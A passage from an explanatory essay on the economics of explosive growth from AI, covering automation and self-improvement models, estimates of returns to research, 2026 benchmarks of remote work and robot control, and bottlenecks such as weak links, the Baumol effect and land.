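where θ (theta) is the number of workers that one unit of capital replaces when a firm uses it as robots, so that 1/θ is the cost of replacing one worker. If α is one-third, robots pay once each worker has equipment worth more than half the price of a robot. With 200,000 dollars of equipment per worker, firms would start to buy robots at a price of 400,000 dollars. At ten million dollars, equipment per worker would first have to reach five million. If it grows by 2 percent a year, that takes about 160 years. If the price of robots also falls by 10 percent a year, it takes 27.

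Once robots are profitable to use, an additional robot is as good as an additional worker, and the economy follows the AK path. The change can be abrupt. In a model that Robin Hanson published in 2001, which uses roughly realistic numbers, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before robots become profitable and by 45 percent a year afterwards. Hanson assumed that the productivity of capital doubles every two years, a pace he took from computer chips. A slower pace would give a smaller jump.

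Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth of this kind will probably arrive at some point, whether or not there are signs of it in current data. The argument is strong if, as it assumes, people can build machines able to do all work at some price. Rising wages can make an expensive robot worth buying, but only if a robot can do the job.

### What machines would have to be able to do

In these models, "everything" means almost literally everything. In Nordhaus's example, an airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles its output per pilot, but with a drone that needs no pilot, output per pilot becomes infinite. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, expected that computers would soon be able to do anything a person can do, but that productivity would not greatly accelerate. Nordhaus thinks that if the first prediction came true, the second would probably be wrong.

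The list of tasks also keeps growing, since people invent new kinds of work while machines take over old ones, so Trammell and Korinek warn against measuring the distance to full automation by counting the tasks in today's job descriptions. They add that new tasks cannot protect workers forever, because people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do new jobs as well as old ones. Nordhaus expects the same result from superintelligent machines, which would automate tasks faster than people could invent them.

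To produce everything, machines would need to do both cognitive work, such as design, accounting, law and management, and physical work, such as mining, construction, repair and care. Much of the physical work goes into making machines. A superintelligence without capable robots could plan a factory but would still have to hire people to build it. Even with full automation, some things, such as land and energy, might remain scarce.

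### Paid remote work in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on cognitive work under conditions close to commercial ones. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

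*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, when the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year.

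In July, longer projects were no harder for the AI systems than shorter ones. They finished some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as coding or digital art, but still failed at some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music. In one of the failures published by the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and delivered a crude 3D model and an attractive picture from an image generator. An automated judge that did not properly examine such files put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 percent, while human evaluators had put it at 6.3 percent.

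Cost matters as much as ability in a model where firms automate when it is profitable. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, each acceptable result would cost at most $950, or about $33 per hour of professional work replaced. At a success rate of 41 percent, the same budget would come to about $13 an hour. A client would also have to pay someone to check which results are acceptable.

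The index draws its projects from 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and excludes physical work and any job that requires dealing directly with the client. A score of 41 percent therefore does not mean that AI can do 41 percent of all remote work.

### Robot control in late 2026

Automation of physical work is further behind, but it has begun to advance quickly. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a benchmark from 25 November, language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of nine models, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine could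 steer the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The main weakness was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, the robot had pressed the box between its palms.

*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF in which a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts on average, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test.

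*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot evaluation company Playground, follows five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

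Robots controlled by AI models are also expensive to run. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average computing cost of 164 dollars. With better software, the same model succeeded every time, in 4 minutes and for about 13 dollars. That is still around 190 dollars an hour for a job that a person finishes in seconds. If progress continues at its pace since September, Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about 12 dollars each. At that price, robots would still be too expensive to use for many of the jobs they could do.

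## Machines that improve themselves and do the research

Robots become cheaper and more capable through research. In the models of the previous section, technology improved at a given rate however many machines there were. If machines also did the research, more and better machines would mean faster progress, which would in turn lead to better machines. This second route to a singularity does not require capable robots, because research on AI software takes place almost entirely on computers.

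### The self-improvement equation

Economists often describe technical progress with the formula

g = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

where g is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research team makes progress half as fast once A has doubled. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well extra researchers add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they speed it up by only 41 percent, because some duplicate each other's work and others have to wait for results.

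As long as people do the research, a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower technological growth. Steady growth requires the number of researchers to keep rising, and in the long run technology grows λ/β times as fast as that number. Economists call λ/β the returns to research. If λ/β is one-third and the number of researchers rises by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year.

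Now suppose that AI does the research. In one case that Trammell and Korinek work out, machines replace researchers but production still needs people. Output is then proportional to A, and so is the stock of machines, because the economy makes machines out of its output. Research effort therefore rises in step with A. The same can happen without any new machines if A measures the efficiency of AI software, since software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in the place of R gives

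g = c · A^(λ−β)

Better technology now makes further ideas harder to find, with strength β, but it also adds researchers, with strength λ. Growth accelerates if λ/β is above one, stays constant if it is exactly one, and fades if it is below one.

When λ is greater than β, technology becomes infinite at the date

t* = 1 / ((λ − β) · g0)

where g0 is the growth rate at the moment AI takes over. To see why, set A to 1 at the start. The quantity A^(−(λ−β)) then also starts at 1, and it falls by the same amount, (λ − β) · g0, every year. When it reaches zero, A is infinite. If g0 is 20 percent and λ − β is 0.5, the yearly fall is 0.1 and the blow-up comes after ten years. Technology is 4 times its initial level after five years and 100 times after nine. If g0 is only 2 percent, the blow-up takes a hundred years.

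Technology can improve a lot even as its growth rate falls. If λ − β is −0.5 and growth starts at 20 percent a year, the rate falls to 10 percent after ten years and 5 percent after thirty, but over those thirty years technology improves 16-fold. At a steady 2 percent, it would not have doubled.

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends on the difference λ − β. The ratio is 2 if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, or if λ is 0.4 and β is 0.2. With initial growth of 20 percent a year, the blow-up comes after 10 years in the first case and 25 in the second. Trammell and Korinek point out that economists have estimated the ratio but can't tell whether both exponents are high or both are low. Economists therefore know more about whether growth would explode than about when.

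### Estimates of the returns to research

For the economy as a whole, Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts the returns to research at about 1/3. With returns that low and a constant population, AI researchers could not sustain even steady growth. With a growing population, handing research to AI would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from one-third to one-half of the population growth rate.

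In computing, by contrast, chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the number of people working on chips has grown only a fifth as fast. This puts λ/β at about 5, provided that the industry drew little on ideas from elsewhere. For AI software, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate to a list of published ones, most of which are somewhat above one.

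| Field | Returns to research, with range | If AI did all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.33 | Growth fades |
| Whole economy, corrected for falling average ability of researchers | 0.6 | Growth fades |
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | Probably fades |
| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | Close to the threshold |
| Computer vision, two studies | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) and 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | Probably explodes |
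| Language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | Explodes |
| Computer chips | 5 | Explodes |

Suppose returns are 1.2 and no work is duplicated. When an AI laboratory doubles the total research it has ever done, its software becomes 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips run 2.3 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much research but takes 87 percent as long. Each later doubling is shorter by the same factor, so infinitely many fit into less than eight times the length of the first. With returns of 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before.

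Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI does all AI research, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if returns were between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back. The more than twenty authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe the evidence on returns as limited, which is consistent with the table, where only the range for language models lies entirely above one.

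### How AI researchers might differ from human ones

These estimates describe research by people, and Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why AI might do better. Each additional human researcher is a separate brain that communicates slowly with the others, whereas additional computing power can also go into larger, better integrated systems, which would raise λ. Some ideas may be hard to find because nobody can keep enough existing knowledge in mind to combine it, and an AI that could hold more at once would face a lower β. The average ability of researchers has also declined as a growing share of the population has gone into research, but a laboratory can copy its best model as many times as its chips allow.

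Aghion and colleagues agree that AI might overcome the limits of human memory. They doubt that it can escape the depletion of easy ideas, and compare research to fishing. AI may be a better fisherman, but "it would not change what is in the pond". Removing duplicated text from training data, Tadepalli's example of an easy gain, could be done only once. An AI that improves itself will use up such gains faster than people did, so β could even rise.

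Even with low returns, AI could give growth a large temporary boost. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months. If research effort increased tenfold and λ were 0.5, technology would at first grow about three times as fast. The boost would fade if λ/β were below one, but it might last long enough for AI to invent machines that can do all other work. Growth would then accelerate for the reasons given in the previous section.

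### AI's share of research in 2026

The self-improvement equation applies fully only once AI does essentially all the research. Chan and colleagues collect the laboratories' own reports of how close they are to that point. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in practically all parts of the company. Google reports using it, to varying degrees, in almost all coding, technical design and work on research ideas.

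Automating 26 percent of research work does not speed up research very much. If AI did that part instantly and people still had to do the rest, the same staff would get through about 1.35 times as much work. At 90 percent they would get through ten times as much, so most of the gain comes as the share approaches 100 percent. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They conclude that the gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

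Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, studies the period before full automation. In this model some research tasks always remain for people, but AI progress can still explode with a fixed number of chips and staff if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of research a chip can do on tasks that AI has already mastered, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks and total AI labour does not grow.

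The efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, just above the threshold of one. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks that AI systems complete half of the time, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

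Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random within plausible ranges, and an explosion followed in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not a probability, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all other inputs together.

The estimate of capability returns may be too high. If each doubling of task length automated 60 percent of the remaining work, AI should have taken over roughly two-thirds of that work in the five months from March to August 2026. At Anthropic it took over about a quarter. Using Anthropic's figures in Tadepalli's formula, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the capability returns from 3.45 to about 1. Five months at one company are weak evidence, and completing work with little supervision is a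 stricter test than succeeding half of the time. But capability returns may be as close to the threshold as efficiency returns are.

### Explosions with partial automation

Growth can also explode when machines do only part of the research and part of production. Aghion and colleagues show this for an economy in which both follow Cobb-Douglas formulas. In production, the exponent α on capital is the fraction of tasks that machines have taken over. In research, the corresponding exponent is ξ (xi). Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and these raise output again, so capital eventually rises in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is one-half, a doubling of A leads to four times as much capital. With a constant population, technology then grows at

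g = c · A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

This has the same form as the self-improvement equation, and growth explodes if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β. Suppose that λ is 1 and that machines take over the same fraction of tasks in production and research. Growth then explodes once that fraction exceeds one-half if the returns to research are 1, or three-quarters if they are 1/3. As α approaches one, ξ/(1 − α) rises without limit, so growth explodes if machines do all production and some of the research, however hard ideas become to find.

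The last step of the published proof of this result was wrong, but the result and its condition did not change. Aghion and colleagues tried to show that the growth rate of technology always exceeds some positive power of A, which would guarantee a blow-up. Philip Trammell noticed the error and provided a correct proof, as Charles Jones records in a note on his own copy of the chapter. Jones later added a link to another proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls elegant.

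The explosion depends more on the Cobb-Douglas assumption than the proof suggests. The assumption sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at exactly one. Aghion and colleagues find that if the elasticity is below one, the remaining human tasks hold back growth, which does not explode until machines can do everything.

### Two feedback loops in one economy

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises a 2026 paper that models AI research together with the rest of the economy. The model has two feedback loops. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and people invest part of it in more chips, which run more AI workers. In the research loop, AI workers design better algorithms and chips, which make AI labour more plentiful and more capable. Growth explodes if a dollar spent on running AI eventually leads to more than a dollar of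 extra output.

Whether growth becomes explosive depends on the labour share, the returns to research on algorithms and hardware, and the fraction of tasks that AI has taken over in each sector. If AI takes over the same fraction in every sector, the threshold is only 13 percent of tasks. Automating 8 percent would be enough to double long-run growth. Automation matters most where the returns to research are high, so automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to reaching the threshold as automating a task in the production of final goods.

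The threshold is so low partly because the model uses Cobb-Douglas formulas. In these, if AI took over 13 percent of workers' tasks, about 13 percent of labour income would go to the owners of machines, and a capital share of one-third would rise to about 42 percent. Aghion and colleagues objected in 2019 that earlier automation should also have raised the capital share, which conflicts with the stable share in the Kaldor facts. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the Cobb-Douglas assumption rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do, and they consider such bottlenecks important, but they find that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks fast enough.

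Close to the threshold, the explosion could take many decades. But in one illustrative calculation, where AI does all software research and a small fraction of tasks in the rest of the economy, the singularity arrives within six years. It can arrive this soon because AI technology improves much faster than the economy grows. If software efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, a λ − β of only 0.18 gives six years in the formula for t*. The calculation ignores bottlenecks, so it shows how fast the feedback could be at best.

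### Why smarter machines may not mean much more output

Davidson and colleagues connect AI research to the whole economy, but an intelligence explosion could stay largely confined to computers if physical tasks are essential to production. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, the larger effect on output would then come through research on physical tasks. If a superintelligent AI speeds up inventions in construction, energy and robotics, and each gain in intelligence speeds them up further, productivity in physical work also explodes, and output follows. But if physical productivity has a fixed maximum, the gains stop there however intelligent the AI becomes. Chan and colleagues add that scientific experiments take time, firms have to create supply chains for specialised materials, and regulators have to approve the results. An AI might design a better battery in an afternoon, but someone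 would still need to charge and discharge it for months to see how long it lasts.

Even the explosion in AI may be limited in scope. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that A usually stands for efficiency in recent economic models, so they describe a rapidly growing number of AI researchers rather than increasingly intelligent ones. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord sees no guarantee that unlimited computing power would help with tasks that lack such a check.

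### Time needed for each round of improvement

In the self-improvement equation, every advance helps with the next one immediately. In practice, AI improves in steps, because a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before it can use it. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so technology stays finite at every date, no matter how much each round adds.

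A true singularity requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take a finite total time. Generations that halve in length, as in the example based on Vinge's essay, meet this condition. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design, each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next doubling. If the rounds instead lasted 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit and no singularity would occur.

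A minimum generation time prevents AI's ability from becoming infinite in a finite time, but growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose each generation doubles AI's ability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. In less than two years, AI's ability would be doubling every month, which is a 4,096-fold gain per year. Ord considers a similar path plausible, in which growth speeds up as machines replace people, settles at a very high constant rate, and finally slows as AI approaches some upper limit.

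Large training runs are the most obvious source of delay. Chan and colleagues report that a run can take three months or more. Laboratories can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or by finding more efficient methods, but nobody knows how much time this can save.

Experiments also need computing power. The limited evidence suggests that software progress alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may learn enough from small experiments, though, and Chan and colleagues regard the question as open. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments. Its estimate of returns also counts only staff as an input to research, although laboratories' computing power grew rapidly over the same years. If some past progress came from running more experiments, the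 returns to research labour alone are lower than 1.07 and may be below the threshold.

Trammell and Korinek describe an extreme version of this problem. If experiments must be done one after another, growth might have a maximum rate that adding researchers cannot raise. AI would then bring growth to that maximum sooner, and growth would stay at that rate unless better technology also made research easier to divide up.

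### Automation that learns from production

AI also needs data, and some of it may come only from ordinary economic activity. Trammell and Korinek suggest that many virtual Einsteins could run short of information about how people do things in the real world. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own successful attempts, but in a field such as biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive tests.

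*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy where work produces data as a by-product, such as a law firm's case files or a hospital's medical records. These data help AI take over more tasks, so workers in effect train their own replacements. The automated tasks produce further data, and data from one task can help automate related ones.

With a fixed number of machines, this process can eventually automate every task, but very slowly. The share of tasks that people still do falls as a power of time. If the share were 10 percent in year 10 and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 1 percent in year 100 and 0.1 percent in year 1,000. If a few data-rich industries mostly learn from each other, they can also be fully automated while the rest of the economy still depends on people.

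In the model, growth explodes at a finite date when the economy can also invest in more machines. This happens even if tasks cannot easily replace one another, additional data bring rapidly diminishing gains and machines wear out quickly. Data improve how machines do their existing tasks and allow them to do new ones. The data also never go out of date, and the result depends heavily on this. Real data do go out of date when products, laws and customers change, and some skills may leave no record that a machine could learn from.

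### Inventors' profits

Faster research can also weaken the incentive to do it. An inventor profits from a better product only until someone else invents a better one, a process that economists call creative destruction. If an invention costs 10 million dollars and earns 5 million a year, it is profitable if the next one arrives after five years, but not if it arrives after one. Aghion and colleagues model every invention as having two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs people. As machines speed up their step, inventions follow each other more quickly, the reward for human research shrinks towards zero, and growth can decline.

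Trammell and Korinek point out that some standard growth models already treat capital as the only input to research without predicting explosive growth. Inventors' profits limit growth in these models, so cheaper or more plentiful researchers do not necessarily speed it up. This objection concerns incentives rather than technical feasibility, and it is weaker if AI lowers the cost of an invention as fast as it shortens its profitable life, if one company makes a whole series of improvements itself, or if a government pays for the research. AI laboratories already release models that replace their own earlier ones within months.

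### What "infinite" output means

In a model where output becomes infinite at a certain date, output passes every finite level before then. In the ten-year example above, technology reaches 100 times its starting level after nine years, 10,000 times after 9.9 years and a million times with less than four days left.

Infinite output is impossible, but some other quantities can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord gives the example of the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when the system's share of correct answers reaches 100 percent.

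Ord expects any real explosion to level off at some limit before the blow-up date. The limit might be the best possible algorithm, the best possible chip or the energy of a single star, or AI progress might stall much earlier. A curve that approaches infinity can still describe the period before the limit better than any other simple curve. The height of the limit determines how advanced technology becomes but has little effect on the timing. In the ten-year example, technology reaches 100 times its starting level only eleven months before it would reach 10,000 times that level.

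## Bottlenecks that slow or stop the growth explosion

Production consists of many tasks, and machines may be slow to master some of them, so production can run into limits long before AI reaches the best possible algorithm or chip. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch because its O-rings, rubber seals between parts of the rocket, had become brittle in the cold, and better engines would not have saved it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the idea that one failed task can ruin the whole product, and economists now call such essential tasks weak links.

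Weak links may explain why computers have not already caused explosive growth. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### The gain from unlimited automation

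Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much richer an economy would become if machines did some of its tasks infinitely well. Let M be the output of those tasks and H the output of all the others. If σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, total output Y follows

Y^(−k) = a · M^(−k) + b · H^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

The weights a and b measure how much each group matters. If σ is below one, k is positive, so M^(−k) shrinks as M grows. Under competition the first term makes up a fraction s of the total, where s is the share of GDP that pays for the tasks in M, and the second term makes up the remaining 1 − s. If M becomes infinite and H does not change, the first term disappears:

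Y_new^(−k) = (1 − s) · Y^(−k)

Raising both sides to the power −1/k gives the gain:

Y_new / Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5 the exponent is 1, and output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a traveller could instantly cover a leg that takes 2 percent of the time, the average speed would rise by about 2 percent. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain would be below 1 percent.

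They also consider all the work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. With σ at 0.3, perfecting this work multiplies output by 1.5^0.43, a gain of 19 percent (the paper prints 18). The gain is 50 percent with σ at 0.5, and output more than triples with σ at 0.75. If σ were one, perfecting even a single task would make output infinite.

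Infinite productivity is a less extreme assumption than it sounds. With σ at 0.5, making cognitive work ten times as productive would raise output by 43 percent, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 50 percent.

### The Baumol effect

This also changes what people spend money on. In the last example, cognitive work starts at a third of GDP and falls to about 5 percent after its tenfold improvement, because it becomes so cheap. Further progress in it then adds little to total output. The other tasks take up 95 percent of spending, so their slow progress limits overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. In the United States, televisions have become cheap while health care and child care have become expensive. Pay also rises in jobs whose productivity has barely changed, because employers there compete for workers with the rest of the economy.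 *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives the example of baristas, who earn about 17 dollars an hour in Washington and 2 or 3 in India. It also quotes an earlier remark by Jones that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

The share of income that goes to computers is some of the best evidence that this applies to digital technology. According to Jones and Tonetti, it rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, although computing power had become vastly more plentiful. If the elasticity were above one, the share should have kept rising. They base their numerical value for the elasticity on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates already include firms' freedom to hand tasks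 from workers to machines, so σ, the elasticity between tasks, should be lower still.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation to judge its future. In their model, either machines or people can do each task, and a firm switches permanently to machines once they become cheaper for that task. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. If a bakery replaces a baker with an oven robot that costs the same, and the robot improves by 3.6 percent a year more than the baker would have, it is twice as productive as the baker after about 20 years.

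Growth in total factor productivity is then the sum of two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people getting better at their tasks with everything else that raises productivity. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks. There are no statistics on this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share for US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Firms automated an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

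The rate of automation matters because, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues, automation raises measured labour productivity even if nobody works any better. Measured with the usual production function, labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. With σ at 0.3, automation at 1.7 percent a year would by itself add 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points. People's own productivity therefore fell by at least 0.1 percent a year. Nearly all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity must come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. To make this plausible, Jones and Tonetti suggest imagining a college graduate today without a computer, who is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays than one in 1950.

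They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Total factor productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have become so good at a fixed set of tasks that their share of income would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, and the tasks still done by workers would have limited growth. For individual industries, except agriculture, the scenario stops automation in 1987, so the losses have less time to build up.

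| Sector | Freeze begins | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth per year | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 12.8% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 3.8 | 1.8% | 50% |

The leads and losses in the table are lower bounds based on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. This assumption fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic, are easy for machines, and vice versa.

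The result is sensitive to how fast machines took over tasks. If they did so only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 percent a year and the machines' lead as low as 0.1 percentage points. Almost all past growth could then have come from sources other than automation. Much of the argument therefore depends on a language model's guesses about factories in 1957, and Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how stable the answers are. The result is less sensitive to σ, and with σ at 0.1 the freeze would still have eliminated 57 percent of growth.

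### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks, and output rises. The returns to research are one-third, the usual estimate for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti run this model with two settings.

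In the first scenario, AI continues past patterns and machines keep their 3.6-point lead. Growth accelerates, but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In the second scenario, machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth rises from 4.2 percent in 2020 to more than 6 percent by 2030 and nearly 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The US economy is not on this second path so far, since labour productivity has grown by only about 2.4 percent a year since the start of 2024.

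Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they eventually do every task, the economy becomes the AK economy with improving machines and growth explodes. If people must always do about 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and growth settles at 19 percent a year if past patterns continue. All three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics which one the economy was on.

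The figure of 19 percent is delicate. It comes from the formula

g = Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, assumed to be 1 percent a year, and Φ (phi) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Φ is 0.95 in the first setting. At 0.90 long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 1 or above there is no steady rate and growth explodes. In the computer setting Φ is about 2. A simplified version of the model, with the same feedback but without the gradual disappearance of weak links, would blow up after about 23 years. The full model takes about 40.

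Jones and Tonetti's estimates are still changing. *Past Automation and Future AI*, a seminar summary by Balsinde (2026), reports that in February 2026 they put machines' lead at 5 points and the automated part of past growth at around half. The March version carries a warning that its numbers may change. In slides that Jones showed at Stanford by 1 May, growth in the faster scenario reached 13 percent by 2040 instead of nearly 10. That scenario is now called "Moore's Law everywhere", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip. The scenario that continues the past barely changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply from July, reports the same 13 percent and an elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Jones's published essay, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), again finds that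 automating all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19 percent, although cognitive labour now makes up half of all inputs. That result also fits an elasticity of 0.2.

### Land and other things machines cannot make

Even if machines could do every task, they would need somewhere to stand. Trammell and Korinek add land to the AK model, with 5 percent of costs:

Y = A · K^0.95 · W^0.05

W is the fixed amount of land. Because it does not grow, output grows at g_A + 0.95 · g_K. In the long run machines grow as fast as the output from which the economy makes them, so g = g_A + 0.95 · g, which gives

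g = g_A / 0.05

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 20 percent. That crosses Nordhaus's threshold, but it is steady exponential growth rather than a Type I or Type II explosion. Without the land constraint, the growth rate would keep rising.

The formula gives the final growth rate but not how soon the economy reaches it. Suppose people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. If machines produced 33 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, as US capital does now, growth would start below 3 percent and take more than a century to reach 10 percent. If they produced a full dollar, growth would start at about 15 percent.

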